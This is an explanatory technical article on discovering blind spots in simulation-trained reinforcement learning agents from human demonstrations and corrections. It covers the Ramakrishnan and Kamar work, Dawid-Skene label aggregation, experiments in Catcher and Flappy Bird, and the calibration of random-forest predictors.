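# Learning where a simulation-trained agent will fail from human demonstrations and corrections

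## Why a simulation-trained agent cannot find its own blind spots

Engineers who build self-driving cars, drones and robots often train the control software in a simulator before using it in the real world, because simulated practice is inexpensive and simulated crashes hurt nobody. But no simulator copies the world completely, and sometimes the missing details change which action is right. A blind spot is a situation in which an agent trained this way acts badly because its representation of the world lacks a feature that matters there. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues first posed the problem of finding blind spots with a person's help.

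In their driving example, a simulator teaches a car to steer, turn and stop, but it contains no emergency vehicles. When an ambulance appears on a real road, the car drives on instead of pulling over. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, the longer journal version of the work, specify that the agent cannot tell an ambulance from a big white car. The hardware may be at fault as well as the training. Matheson (2019), in *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, describes a car that lacks the sensors to distinguish the two, so a siren and flashing lights do not change what it perceives.

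The car in the example learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the standard model. At each step, the agent receives some indication of the state of its environment and chooses an action. It then receives a number, the reward, but isn't told which action would have been best. Its task is to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that earns as much reward as possible over the long run.

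Kaelbling and colleagues begin by assuming, for simplicity, that the agent perceives the exact state of its environment. Blind spots arise where that assumption fails, so the real state and the observation need separate definitions. The real state is the full situation in the world, including whether the white vehicle is an ambulance. The observation is what the agent perceives of it. A feature is one of the quantities that describe a state or an observation, such as the vehicle's size, colour or distance. If the agent lacks the feature "emergency vehicle", two real states that differ only in that feature give it the same observation.

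### The definition

Ramakrishnan and colleagues model the simulator as a Markov decision process, the usual formal setting for reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule for the reward. They model the real world as a partially observable process, in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. Both models have the same actions, and the possible observations in the real world are the simulator's states. The agent therefore represents the real world with only the information that was sufficient in the simulator, but the consequences of its actions depend on real states that it cannot tell apart using that information.

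Feedback comes from an oracle, a source that does see the real state. Usually one thinks of a person, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that another machine with different sensors could serve, since a camera detects colour and a laser scanner detects shape. The oracle's judgement takes the form of a function A(s, a), which returns 0 if action a is acceptable in real state s and 1 if it is not. Write π(o) for the action that the agent's policy picks on observation o. Then:

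o is a blind spot if there is at least one real state s that produces o and for which A(s, π(o)) = 1.

The 2018 paper has the same formula over "simulator states", which are observations under another name.

Blind spots therefore depend on both the policy and the world, so an agent with the same limited perception but a different policy would have different blind spots. They also depend on A, so an oracle who tolerates more will find fewer blind spots in the same agent, which matters in the experiments.

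A single real state in which the agent acts unacceptably makes the corresponding observation a blind spot, however rare that state is. If the car passes a thousand large white vehicles correctly and the next one is an ambulance, the observation "large white vehicle" is a blind spot. This definition suits settings where errors have serious consequences, because counting successes would hide the rare failures that matter. It also means that one rejection of the agent's action by the oracle is enough to identify a blind spot.

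A single unacceptable action proves that an observation is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable ones can prove that it is safe, because a real state nobody has encountered yet may produce the same observation and require a different action. The definition also ignores how often the agent errs. An observation on which it errs once in a million encounters counts the same as one on which it errs half the time, so an agent that asks for help at every blind spot will mostly ask when nothing is wrong.

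This makes it easy to misread the method's output, which is the estimated probability, for each observation, that at least one bad real state lies behind it. Ramakrishnan, quoted by Matheson, describes the question as how likely the agent is to make a mistake in a situation that has drawn mixed signals, which taken literally is a different quantity. If one in a thousand white vehicles is an ambulance, the chance of a mistake at the next white vehicle is 0.1%, but the correct blind-spot probability is 1. Deciding whether the risk of a crash justifies asking for help also requires knowing how often the bad state occurs.

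### Why the agent gets no warning

An agent's estimate of its own uncertainty can help reveal a blind spot only when the unfamiliar situation looks unfamiliar. Ramakrishnan and colleagues review several good techniques for estimating uncertainty, including one in which a robot moves slowly where it is unsure of its predictions and speeds up where it is confident. But the agent computes any such estimate from what it observes, and to the agent an ambulance looks like the large white cars it passed many times in the simulator, where driving on was always right. Its confidence is high, and deserved for large white cars, so in the 2018 paper's phrase, the car "will confidently keep driving" when it meets an ambulance.

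Outlier detectors fail for the same reason. They flag cases that are far from the training data, but they have to measure that distance using the features the agent has. If an ambulance matches a white car from the training data in all of those features, its distance is zero, so the detector doesn't flag it.

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) models an agent that starts out aware of only some of the states in its world and becomes aware of others as it reaches them. This works when a new state looks new to the agent. But meeting ambulances every day will not add to the car's set of observations, because each ambulance produces an observation the car has already had.

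The closest earlier work is on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) distinguish errors that a model makes with low confidence from those it makes with high confidence. Asking for labels where the model is unsure will find the low-confidence errors but miss the high-confidence ones. In their example, a classifier that has seen only black dogs and white or brown cats may learn to use colour alone, because colour is enough to separate the two groups, and then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. To find such errors, they group similar cases and ask an oracle a limited number of questions about the groups that look most promising.

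The car's problem is similar to the dog classifier's but worse, because the classifier had the shape of the nose and the whiskers among its features and did not use them, while the car has no feature corresponding to "ambulance". (Agents that have a feature but have learned to ignore it are a separate case, which Ramakrishnan's *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration* discusses as selective attention.) Ramakrishnan and colleagues also give three reasons why the search method does not carry over directly to agents. An agent's situations depend on its own or the person's earlier actions, so they can't be treated as independent draws the way a classifier's test cases can. Several actions may be acceptable in one state, whereas a picture has a single correct label. And some mistakes are catastrophic, so finding the rare ones matters more than average accuracy.

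### Why more training does not help, and a new policy may not either

More practice in the same simulator cannot help, because the simulator never presents the distinction. Extra training can only make the car better at driving past white cars. Engineers can also vary the simulator. In domain randomisation, for instance, they train the agent on many variants of a task so that the real world will look like one more variant. This makes policies more robust to changes in things the agent perceives, but it relies on the agent already perceiving enough to act well, because more variants do not add a missing feature.

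Adding the missing feature is the right remedy once engineers know what it is, but they usually learn that from the failure. If the agent learns its representation with a neural network, they cannot specify the features in advance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore put discovering blind spots first, so that the representation and the policy can be repaired later.

Even if the car receives feedback on real roads, using it to correct the policy directly won't work. The policy gives one answer per observation, and an ambulance and a large white car look the same to the car but need different answers. If the car learns from the ambulance to pull over, it will also stop for every large white car, and if it learns from the white cars to drive on, it won't pull over for the next ambulance.

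The damage from such a merger has no upper limit. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan show this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* with a world of two states that give the same observation. In each state, one of two actions gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. The rewarded action differs between the states. An agent that could tell the states apart would get R at every step. An agent that always takes the same action gets R once at best, then −R at every step forever. If a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, with γ below 1, the gap between the two totals is 2γR/(1 − γ). With R = 10 and γ = 0.9, the first agent gets 100 and the second −80, and raising R can make the gap arbitrarily large. Choosing between the actions with equal probability at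 each step gives an expected total of zero, which is better than −80 but still far below 100.

This is a worst case, and an agent can sometimes avoid it. In the same example, an agent that alternates between the two actions does almost perfectly, because it can infer its current state from its last action. Memory helps when the history contains information that the current observation lacks. In the ambulance case, it helps only if something earlier on the road revealed that the vehicle was an ambulance.

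Some blind spots don't involve a real conflict. If a cautious action, such as slowing down a little, is acceptable in every real state that produces the same observation, changing the policy to take that action removes the blind spot and is the easier fix. The case for leaving the policy alone is strongest where no such action exists.

For those cases, Ramakrishnan and colleagues keep the policy and train a separate predictor that estimates the probability that an observation is a blind spot. When the probability exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the oracle what to do. Otherwise it acts as before. The oracle is a person who sees the real state and can therefore make a choice that the agent doesn't have enough information to make. This person must be available and respond quickly, which is difficult on a motorway.

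### The assumption that carries the method

A person can give feedback on only a small part of the situations the agent will meet, so the predictor has to generalise from observations with feedback to observations without. Both papers assume that blind spots correlate with features the agent can perceive, rather than occurring at random. The car can perceive that a vehicle is large and white, though not that it is an ambulance. If the oracle's objections cluster on large white vehicles, the predictor can flag one at a distance or angle that never came up during feedback.

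The car doesn't need the missing feature to flag the situation. It would need that feature to tell the ambulance from the white car and act correctly, but it can already tell large white vehicles from the rest of the traffic, which is enough for flagging.

Suppose instead that the car must make way for unmarked police cars, which are ordinary models in ordinary colours, distinguished only by a siren the car cannot hear. The oracle objects once about a grey saloon, once about a blue hatchback and once about a red estate. The agent can remember these three observations, and all three are blind spots by the definition, but they don't help it predict whether the oracle would object about a green van. For vehicles without feedback, the predictor can only use the overall rate of objections. That rate is the same for all of them, so any threshold flags either every vehicle or none, and the agent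 is again left to ask always or never. Lakkaraju and colleagues state the general result for classifiers, which is that no learning algorithm will beat blind search if the available features cannot characterise the errors.

How often the assumption holds in practice is an empirical question that neither driving example can settle. The assumption seems plausible for many physical objects, which tend to differ from one another in several ways at once. It is less plausible when someone has deliberately made an object look ordinary.

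### Two games and a simulated judge

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two small video games. They trained an agent in one version of each game, which represented the simulator, then moved it to an altered version, which represented the real world.

In Catcher, fruit falls from the top of the screen, and the agent can move a paddle left or right along the bottom or leave it still. The agent observes three numbers: the paddle's horizontal position and the fruit's horizontal and vertical positions. In the training version, its reward is the width of the screen minus the horizontal distance between paddle and fruit, so it learns to move underneath the fruit. The altered version differs only on the right half of the screen, where some fruits are bad. For a bad fruit, the reward is the horizontal distance, so the agent gets more reward by moving away, and it receives an additional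 penalty of −100 if the paddle is directly underneath. The agent's observations do not include the type of fruit.

Suppose a screen is ten units wide, with the paddle at position 6 and the fruit at position 8. If the fruit is good, staying put earns 8, moving one step right earns 9, and moving two steps earns 10. If the fruit is bad, the same three positions earn 2, 1 and −100. At each position, the agent's observation is the same whether the fruit is good or bad, so the policy trained in the simulator moves right either way.

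The other game is a variant of Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to pass through the gap between an upper and a lower pipe. The agent observes the heights of the two pipes and of the bird, the bird's velocity, and the distance to the pipes. It can flap to rise or do nothing and fall. It gets +10 for passing a pipe, −10 for crashing, and +0.1 each time it flies above a certain height. The training version mixes high and low pipes, and the agent learns to fly high and swoop down when it has to. In the altered version, some pipes are steel and some are copper, but the agent cannot perceive which. Steel pipes work as before. Copper pipes close to the ground can cause a heavy wind, so near copper pipes the agent gets the +0.1 for flying low and −100 for flying high.

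Both games are designed to satisfy the correlation assumption, or very nearly. Bad fruit falls only on the right, and the agent observes the fruit's horizontal position. The wind comes from copper pipes near the ground, and the agent observes the pipes' heights. The experiments can therefore show how well the method learns when there is a pattern to find, but they give little idea of what happens when the pattern is weak.

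No person took part. A program played the oracle, in three steps. Ramakrishnan and colleagues first trained a second agent on the altered game with all the features available. This gave them a value Q(s, a) for every real state and action: the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Next they computed how much each action loses against the best action a\* in the same state:

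ΔQ = Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a).

Finally, they sorted all these losses from smallest to largest and chose a cut-off δ. An action is acceptable if its loss is below δ. The same program can supply demonstrations by showing the agent what it would do, or corrections by checking whether the agent's actions are acceptable.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used two versions of the oracle. The strict oracle accepts only the best action. The lenient oracle accepts every action whose loss falls below a given percentile of all the losses in the game, the 95th in Catcher and the 70th in Flappy Bird, so it rejects roughly the worst 5% of possible mistakes in Catcher and the worst 30% in Flappy Bird. They chose these percentiles because the results were intuitive. For example, being too close to a bad fruit counts as unacceptable. The percentiles rank mistakes within one game and don't correspond to a fixed amount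 of harm, so "lenient" does not mean the same thing in the two games.

The choice of oracle also changes what the predictor has to find. Under the strict oracle, nearly every observation with a fruit on the right of the Catcher screen should count as a blind spot, because the fruit might be bad and the agent moves towards it, even when the fruit is so far away that the mistake is easy to undo. Under the lenient oracle, only the dangerous part of that region counts. Both papers describe blind spots as places where the agent makes a high-cost error, which fits the lenient oracle much better. A score against the strict oracle measures how well the predictor finds any departure from the best action, including departures that do little harm.

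## Recording feedback and turning disagreement into labels

An oracle judges actions in real states, but the blind-spot predictor has to learn about observations. The agent therefore keeps a list of labels for each observation. Each time it receives feedback, it adds a 0 (acceptable action) or a 1 (unacceptable action) to the list for its current observation. After a week of supervised driving, the list for "large white vehicle behind" might be 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, because four of the vehicles were ordinary and one was an ambulance.

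Ramakrishnan and colleagues compare five procedures for filling these lists. All five produce the same kind of data, but a 1 is stronger evidence under some procedures than others.

### Five recording procedures

With corrections, the agent acts in the real world while the oracle watches. At each step, the agent receives an observation and its policy picks an action. The oracle, who sees the real state, checks that action. If it is acceptable, the oracle does nothing and the agent records a 0. If it is unacceptable, the oracle stops the agent and supplies another action. The agent records a 1, carries out the replacement, and then returns to its own policy. The replacement action keeps the run safe but is not part of the label.

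In a demonstration, the person performs the whole task while the agent only watches. At each real-world state, the agent receives its usual observation and computes the action it would have taken. If that action matches the person's, the agent records a 0, on the assumption that every action the person takes is acceptable. If the actions differ, it records a 1, which marks only the mismatch because nobody has judged the agent's action.

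A reviewed demonstration starts the same way. Afterwards, the oracle goes back over every real state in which its action differed from the agent's and judges whether the agent's action would have been acceptable. If so, the label changes from 1 to 0. Otherwise it stays 1, which now means that the oracle has rejected the action. In practice, the review needs a recording that shows the person the real state, because the agent's observations leave out the feature that matters.

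The remaining two procedures are experimental comparisons. In both, a program draws real states at random from the whole game. The oracle judges the agent's action in each state in one procedure, while in the other the agent compares its action with the oracle's and records whether they match. Ramakrishnan and colleagues concede in the 2018 paper that no person would give feedback this way. They include the random conditions because standard classifier training assumes independent draws, which random states provide. Any policy, whether the agent's or the person's, visits some states far more often than others.

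| Procedure | Who chooses the real states | What decides the label | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | The agent, except where the oracle redirects it | The oracle's judgement of the agent's action | The oracle did not object | The oracle rejected the action |
| Demonstrations | The person performing the task | Comparison of the agent's action with the person's | Same action | Different action, which may still be acceptable |
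| Reviewed demonstrations | The person performing the task | The same comparison, then the oracle's judgement of each differing action | Same action, or a different one that the oracle accepts | Different action that the oracle rejects |
| Random states with judgement | Chance | The oracle's judgement of the agent's action | The oracle accepts the action | The oracle rejects the action |
| Random states with comparison | Chance | Comparison of the agent's action with the oracle's | Same action | Different action, which may still be acceptable |

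This design lets the experimenters change one thing at a time. Corrections and reviewed demonstrations differ only in whose policy leads to the real states, while plain and reviewed demonstrations differ only in what happens to harmless mismatches.

### Two ways a label can be wrong

Ideally, an observation would be labeled 1 if it is a blind spot and 0 if it is safe. A single piece of feedback cannot determine this label because it concerns only one real state, and whether an observation is a blind spot depends on every real state that produces it.

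The first kind of error follows from this. When the car drives past an ordinary white van, 0 is the correct judgement of that moment, but it is the wrong label for the observation "large white vehicle" because that observation is a blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this state representation noise. It comes from the agent's perception, so it affects all five procedures, and no way of asking the oracle can remove it.

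An oracle who judges the agent's own action never labels a safe observation 1, but may label a blind spot 0 any number of times. With corrections, reviewed demonstrations and judged random states, a single 1 is therefore enough to identify a blind spot, while 0s only make one less likely. How many 0s are enough to be reasonably sure depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how much effort it takes to collect more feedback.

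Comparing actions adds an error in the opposite direction. Suppose the person overtakes a slow lorry on a clear road, while the agent would have stayed behind it. Both actions are acceptable, but the agent records a 1 because they differ. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this action mismatch noise. It labels safe observations as unacceptable, so with plain demonstrations a single 1 no longer proves that the agent's action was unacceptable. If the agent treated every mismatch as a mistake, it would ask for help wherever its style differs from the person's.

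The strict oracle causes few of these false alarms because it accepts only the best action, so it would reject the agent's action in nearly every mismatch. The lenient oracle causes more, because the agent's action often differs from the oracle's but is still acceptable. The lenient oracle also leaves fewer blind spots, so the agent has to find fewer true cases among more false alarms.

Later research on a related problem adopted the recording procedures but not the treatment of errors. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses approval, corrections and demonstrations to teach an agent which of its actions have unwanted side effects, such as dirtying a rug while pushing a box across a room. Its method for learning from feedback requires the agent's representation to be rich enough to learn about the side effects.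 An agent that perceives the rug can tell a harmful push from a harmless one, so it does not have to reconcile conflicting labels for a single observation.

That requirement removes the first kind of error but not the second. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) includes a feedback format called "demo-action mismatch", in which the robot labels all of its actions that differ from the demonstration as unacceptable. If the person has not said how bad an unacceptable action is, it is treated as a severe side effect, which carries a penalty of 10, rather than a mild one, which carries 5. A harmless difference in style therefore enters the training data as a severe fault. Anand and Saisubramanian also infer more from each correction than Ramakrishnan and colleagues do. After an interruption, their robot assumes that every action except the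 one the person supplied is unacceptable in that state. This produces more labels per interruption, but some of them will be wrong whenever several actions would have been acceptable.

### Estimating the error rates without knowing the answers

Some of the conflict in a list of labels comes from real danger and some from false alarms. Knowing how often each kind of observation produces a 1 would help separate them. But measuring those rates requires knowing which observations are blind spots, which is what the labels are used to find out.

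The same circular problem arises in medicine when several observers record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the observers' error rates in this situation. Their method is still a common baseline in research on combining labels from many people, for example in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026). Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose it because it has few parameters to estimate, handles sparse data and has a good record across different problems.

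In the original setting, each observer has a separate set of error rates. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use one set for all labels, since all of them come from the same oracle. The visited observations take the place of the patients, and the hidden truth about each is whether it is safe or a blind spot. The method then has three unknown numbers. One is α, the share of blind spots among the visited observations. The other two make up the table of error rates, which statisticians call a confusion matrix:

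| True class | Acceptable label (0) | Unacceptable label (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 − p | p |
| Blind spot | 1 − q | q |

The rate of unacceptable labels is p in safe observations and q in blind spots. An observation with k labels, m of them unacceptable, is a blind spot with probability b.

The algorithm starts by setting b to the share of unacceptable labels, m/k, for each observation. It then alternates between two steps. The first estimates the three unknowns as if the current values of b were correct:

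α = the average of b over all observations

q = Σ b·m / Σ b·k

p = Σ (1 − b)·m / Σ (1 − b)·k

An observation with b = 0.9 thus contributes nine tenths of its labels to the estimate for blind spots and one tenth to the estimate for safe observations. The second step uses Bayes' rule to recompute b for each observation from these rates:

b = α qᵐ (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ᵐ / [α qᵐ (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ᵐ + (1 − α) pᵐ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᵐ]

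The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. This is expectation maximisation, a general technique for fitting models with hidden quantities. Dawid and Skene describe it in their abstract as slow but sure.

In a small example, four observations have ten labels each, containing 0, 1, 1 and 5 mismatches, so the starting values of b are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The first step gives a blind-spot share of 0.175, a mismatch rate of about 0.39 in blind spots and a rate of about 0.13 in safe observations. With those rates, the second step lowers the two observations with one mismatch from 0.1 to about 0.03 and raises the one with five from 0.5 to about 0.89. Another round brings them to about 0.01 and 0.99. The algorithm can identify the blind spot without knowing in advance which observation it is, because two groups with different mismatch rates fit the labels better than one group would.

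The starting values also determine which group is called "safe" and which is called "blind spot", because the model would fit the labels equally well if the names and their corresponding rates were swapped. Starting from the share of unacceptable labels gives the name "blind spot" to the group with more objections.

When the oracle judges the agent's own action, safe observations never receive an unacceptable label, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues fix p at 0 and the algorithm estimates only α and q. The second term of the denominator in the formula for b is then 0 whenever m is at least 1, which makes b equal to 1. Applied to the four observations above, this constraint would turn three of them into certain blind spots, including the two with a single 1 in ten. If the same lists came from plain demonstrations, the algorithm would have to estimate all three unknowns and would reach different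 conclusions.

It can only do so if observations have enough labels. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) finds that when annotators give yes-or-no labels, three informative annotators are enough to recover their error rates. One is generally not enough, nor are two without further information. An annotator is informative if the chance of a "yes" depends on the true answer. In the blind-spot setting, repeated labels for one observation take the place of the annotators, and a simple count also gives three. With two labels per observation, the data are the shares of observations with zero, one and two mismatches. These shares must add up to 1, so only two are independent, which is too few to determine three unknowns. Three labels per observation give three independent shares. Corrections have only two unknowns, so two labels per observation can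 be enough.

The calculation also assumes that labels are independent given the true class, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies as the key assumption of the Dawid-Skene model. Feedback from continuous driving can violate this assumption. If an ambulance follows the car for ten seconds and the car's observation hardly changes, the agent may add ten 1s to one list. The formula then counts one encounter with an ambulance as ten separate pieces of evidence.

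### A worked example, and why a majority vote fails

Suppose the algorithm has settled on a blind-spot share of 20%, a mismatch rate of 10% in safe observations and a rate of 50% in blind spots. An observation has ten labels from demonstrations, three of them mismatches. Before looking at the labels, the odds that it is a blind spot are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Each mismatch is five times as likely in a blind spot as in a safe observation (0.5/0.1), and each match is 5/9 as likely (0.5/0.9). The odds become:

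0.25 × 5³ × (5/9)⁷ ≈ 0.51

which is a probability of about 0.34. If five of the ten labels are mismatches, the odds are 0.25 × 5⁵ × (5/9)⁵ ≈ 41, and the probability is about 0.98. Exchanging one match for a mismatch multiplies the odds by nine, so the estimate changes from doubtful to nearly certain within two labels. At four mismatches it is about 0.82.

A majority vote would instead give each observation its most common label. It would label the observations with three and four mismatches safe and tie on the one with five. Under the rates in the example, a blind spot gets six or more mismatches in ten only 38% of the time, so a majority vote misses most blind spots. If the agent flags every observation whose estimated probability of being a blind spot exceeds one half, it flags those with four or more mismatches. This finds 83% of the blind spots and wrongly flags just over 1% of the safe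 observations.

Collecting more labels makes a majority vote more likely to miss blind spots where the agent is wrong less than half the time. If blind spots produce mismatches 30% of the time, mismatches will be the majority for about 5% of blind spots with ten labels each, and for almost none with a hundred. This happens because the vote measures whether the agent is usually wrong, while a blind spot is an observation for which the agent is wrong at least once. Hanada and Futami make a related point about evaluating classifiers, which is that neither more examples nor a majority vote will in general remove the bias that mistaken labels introduce.

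Matheson illustrates the difference with a car that acts correctly nine times out of ten in the ambulance situation. A majority vote would label the situation safe, but the Dawid-Skene algorithm can still label it a blind spot, depending on where the labels came from. One objection in ten is conclusive if the labels came from corrections. With demonstrations and the rates in the example, one mismatch in ten makes the probability of a blind spot only 0.6%, because a safe observation would be expected to produce that many mismatches.

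Because all labels share one table of error rates, the algorithm amounts to a cut-off, learned from the data, on the share of unacceptable labels. In the example, the cut-off is near 27% for long lists, compared with 50% for a majority vote. Results from crowd labelling do not carry over directly, because with a crowd the algorithm can also learn which people to trust, but they do indicate when the adjustment is worthwhile. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations with three, five or seven votes per item, in which Dawid-Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. The gap was 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they reported false ones. Labels for blind spots usually have that imbalance, since every acceptable label on a blind spot is a missed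 positive.

However, *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a majority vote did better than Dawid-Skene with 10 to 20 annotators of relatively high quality, because Dawid-Skene, the more complex method, overfitted to noise. This isn't a strong objection to using Dawid-Skene here, because a label of "acceptable" is a poor guide to whether an observation is a blind spot, even when a careful person gave it.

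### One error rate for all blind spots

The table of error rates has a single row for all blind spots, but in real driving the dangerous real state would be more common in some blind spots than in others. For example, perhaps two in five large white vehicles near a hospital are ambulances, compared with one in twenty on a country road. If the car can perceive its surroundings, these are two different observations, and both are blind spots. An estimate of q that is accurate near the hospital will be far too high for the country road.

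With corrections, the mistake lasts until the first objection. With a blind-spot share of 20% again and an estimated q of 50%, the formula gives a blind-spot probability of about 0.02% after ten acceptable labels and no objection. If the dangerous real state actually occurs 5% of the time, the correct figure is about 13%. The agent is much too confident that it has no blind spot there, but as soon as it meets an ambulance and the oracle stops it, the estimate jumps to 1 and stays there.

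There is no such moment with demonstrations. Suppose the actions differ in every dangerous real state and, harmlessly, in 10% of the others. If a blind spot's dangerous variant turns up 5% of the time, its mismatch rate is 14.5%, much closer to the 10% of a safe observation than to the 50% the algorithm assumes for a blind spot. After a hundred labels, including fifteen mismatches, the formula gives a probability below one in a hundred billion that the observation is a blind spot. Further demonstrations would only lower it. The calculation is therefore most likely to miss the rare dangers that the definition was written to include.

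Allowing for some items being harder to label than others would not help much with blind spots. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the Dawid-Skene model takes no account of such differences. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension, GLAD, that does. It sets the probability of a correct label to 1/(1 + exp(−ability × easiness)), with one ability for each annotator and one easiness for each item. If 99 of 100 labels for an observation are acceptable, the observation could still be either safe and easy to label, with each label correct 99% of the time, or a blind spot so hard to label that each is correct 1% of the time. Both explanations fit the labels equally well. Choosing between them takes information beyond these 100 labels, such as a review of the one mismatch or the labels of similar observations.

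### The comparison in Catcher

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the Dawid-Skene step in Catcher with a majority vote and with no aggregation. Without aggregation, every label goes to the classifier as a separate training example, so an observation with nine 0s and one 1 appears ten times, nine of them marked safe. The rest of the training was the same for all three methods. They used feedback that records mismatches, from random states and from demonstrations, because they expected aggregation to matter most there. They varied the number of labels and averaged the results over 25 runs of the whole experiment.

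They compared the methods by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged observations that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that are flagged, and is high only if both shares are high. They gave more weight to observations that the agent's policy visits often, and scored only observations that had received feedback. The comparison therefore measures how well each method cleans up the labels it has, but does not test how well the resulting predictor extends to new observations.

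On random states, Dawid-Skene did much better than majority vote or a classifier trained on the raw labels, with both the strict and the lenient oracle. Majority vote labeled most observations safe because matches were far more common than mismatches. The classifier trained on the raw labels poorly estimated how common blind spots were.

When states are chosen at random, the game fits the algorithm's assumption of a single error rate unusually well. A bad fruit is equally likely to appear anywhere on the right half of the screen, so the dangerous variant is about equally common at every blind spot. The assumption would fit less well in a world with hospitals and country roads, where the dangerous variant could be more common in some places than in others.

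All the scores were lower on demonstrations, partly because a skilled player avoids some of the blind spots. With the strict oracle, Dawid-Skene still scored higher than majority vote and no aggregation, though by less. With the lenient oracle, it did no better than majority vote, but both did much better than no aggregation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report similar trends in Flappy Bird.

They trace the difficulty to the safe observations, which in Catcher fall into two groups. On the left half of the screen, where all fruit is good, the agent and an optimal demonstrator always choose the same action, so there are no mismatches. Some observations on the right half are also safe, for instance when a bad fruit is still far away and the agent's move towards it does no harm yet. The demonstrator moves away from the bad fruit there, so the agent records mismatches. With the blind spots, this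 makes three groups with different mismatch rates, but the algorithm has only two classes. It separates the observations with no mismatches from all the others, which puts the safe observations on the right in the same class as the blind spots.

More feedback does not correct this. In a further Catcher experiment with optimal demonstrations and 50,000 labels, the Dawid-Skene step classified only 47.7% of observations correctly, slightly worse than chance. The algorithm had separated the part of the game that matches the simulator from the part that does not. But much of the part that differs is safe, and the mismatches alone did not distinguish that safe portion from the rest.

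## Training the blind-spot predictor and checking it

The Dawid-Skene step gives every observation that received feedback an estimated label, "blind spot" or "safe", and a confidence in that label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues then train a classifier on the features the agent perceives to predict labels for observations without feedback.

### The training procedure

The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort cases with a series of simple questions about their features. For Catcher, a tree might check whether the fruit is on the right half of the screen, then whether it is close to the paddle, and predict a blind spot if both are true. A single tree often fits its training data too closely and does badly on new cases, as Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) explain in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*. A forest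 therefore trains each tree on a different random sample of the data and considers only a few randomly chosen features for each question. An observation's score is roughly the share of trees that classify it as a blind spot.

Each label is weighted in proportion to its confidence. If Dawid-Skene gives an observation a 34% chance of being a blind spot, the observation is labeled safe in the training data but gets less weight than one with a 1% chance.

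Ramakrishnan and colleagues choose the forest's settings, such as how many trees it has and how deep they grow, by drawing combinations at random and testing each with three-fold cross-validation. They split the data into three parts, train on two, compute the F1 score on the third, and repeat until each part has served as the test. They keep the combination with the highest average F1. Because the only labels are the Dawid-Skene estimates, the search favours settings that reproduce those estimates, including any mistakes in them.

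If only one observation in ten is a blind spot, a forest can be right nine times out of ten by calling everything safe. Adding copies of the blind-spot examples until both classes are the same size is meant to prevent this. But if the copying comes before the data is split, the same blind spot can end up in both the training and the test part, and the forest gets credit for recognising a case it has already seen. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, therefore balances the classes only inside the training parts.

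For the final round, Ramakrishnan and colleagues hold back 30% of the data, balance the rest and train a random forest on it with the best-performing settings. They then score the held-back observations and try different thresholds, keeping the one at which the share flagged equals the share of blind spots that Dawid-Skene estimated.

### What balancing does to the scores

Suppose blind spots make up 10% of the data, so the odds of a blind spot are 1 to 9. Balancing the classes means including each blind spot nine times, which multiplies the odds by nine. To turn a score back into a probability, one converts it to odds, divides by nine, and converts the result back:

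score 0.5: odds 1, divided by 9 = 1/9, probability 0.1

score 0.9: odds 9, divided by 9 = 1, probability 0.5

A score of 0.5 therefore means only that the observation is as likely to be a blind spot as the average one. In general, for a score s and a ratio β of blind spots to safe observations (here 1/9), the probability is

p = βs / (βs + 1 − s).

Phelps and colleagues discuss this formula for the equivalent case of balancing the data by keeping only a fraction β of the common class. The formula assumes that the scores are correct probabilities for the balanced data, and they show that this assumption fails with random forests. When they trained forests to predict wildfires in part of Alberta and corrected the scores this way, the predicted number of fires depended on settings that should not have mattered, and the largest prediction was more than 40% above the smallest. One reason is that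 the correction magnifies small differences between scores near the top of the scale. In a simulation that kept 3% of the common class, the highest scores from two forests were 0.984 and 0.952, and the formula turned these into 0.649 and 0.373. They recommend methods that learn the relation between scores and probabilities from data.

Copying rare examples seems to distort predicted probabilities less than discarding common ones. Liu measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies for two kinds of tree-based model on five public datasets. The gap was 0.052 without balancing, 0.064 with copying and 0.186 with discarding. F1 rose slightly in both cases, so checking F1 alone would have missed the harm.

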